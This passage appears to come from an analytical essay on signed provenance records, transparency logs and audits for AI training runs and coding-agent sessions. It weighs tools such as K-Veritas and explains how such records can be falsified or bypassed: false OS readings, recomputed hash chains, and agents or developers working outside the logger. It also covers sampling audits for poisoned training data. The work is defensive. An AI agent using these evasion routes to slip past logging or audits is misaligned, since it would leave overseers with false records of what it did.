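Complete logs are also risky to keep. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 log entries across 16 of the 45 sessions. Kainan and Hershman want logs to be as complete as possible, so a company that follows their advice would have to protect the logs or remove such strings before signing. Khan and K S's prototype stores no prompts, messages or file contents, which makes its records safer to keep, but an auditor couldn't use them to find out what the developer asked the agent to do.

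An independent signer removes the easiest way to falsify a record. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) describe K-Veritas, a program they built to have records of research experiments signed independently. The researcher types `kveritas run` before the usual training command. K-Veritas then records what the training script prints, the digests of the source files, and the computer's processor, memory and GPU use. At the end it sends a single digest of the record to a separate service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. The service does not receive the training data.

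K-Veritas is in use and has a public registry. One entry covers a small language model that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes. The researcher withheld 50 data files from the published bundle, but the signed record includes their digests, so someone with the same files could check them against it. K-Veritas also counts failed and interrupted runs, so a researcher can't hide attempts made with it, but it can't count attempts made without it.

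K-Veritas is weak because it runs on the researcher's own computer. Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone who controls the operating system can feed it false readings, and many researchers have that control. The signing service couldn't detect this, because it receives only a digest. A script could also keep the GPU busy while printing invented results. Keita and Homan reply that cheating now requires real computation or a modified operating system, whereas previously results could be faked with a text editor. That is a fair argument for K-Veritas as a deterrent, but a determined cheat could still produce false records.

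K-Veritas can also record the actions of AI agents. It logs each action of the chosen kinds before the action takes effect, so an agent can't leave one out of a recorded session unless it can bypass the logging. A developer can still start another session without K-Veritas.

Trusted hardware, as in Atlas, makes it much harder to tamper with the operating system unnoticed. Keita and Homan plan to add hardware support for the same reason. But this hardware doesn't show whether the approved software is doing something sensible or whether its data is genuine, much as TanStack's accurate provenance didn't reveal the malware.

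A transparency log keeps a signer from quietly replacing a claim once an investigation begins, but it doesn't test whether the claim is true. The IETF's SCITT group states in its charter (included in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt) Internet Drafts*) that it won't define ways to prevent authenticated issuers from making false claims. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), which describes recording AI-assisted programming on a blockchain, suggests in-toto attestations as the remedy for what it calls a "fabrication-before-commit gap". The attestations would help only if someone other than the person fabricating the record signed them.

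A log that stays with its owner gives even less protection. Khan and K S's prototype chains its log entries by digest and detected a change to one entry in the middle. But someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute all the later digests without detection, unless somebody else had saved the last digest.

Audits can test whether the signed claims are true. Repeating a large training run is usually too expensive, but an auditor could use Sharif's Merkle tree to check a random sample of the training documents. The provider has already signed the root, so it can't swap a document after learning which ones the auditor has chosen. If 1% of the documents are unlicensed, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 250 of 15 million documents are poisoned, the auditor would need to sample about 180,000 for the same chance of drawing one, and would then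 have to recognise it. The auditor can also sample only the corpus that the provider signed, and the provider may have trained the model on a different one.

Auditing an agent's code takes less work than auditing a training run. Kainan and Hershman's session logs can include the digest of each file after the agent writes it. An auditor can fetch the logs, check them against the digests in the signed record, and compare the file digests they contain with the committed files. If a file doesn't match, either a person edited it afterwards or a session is missing from the record.
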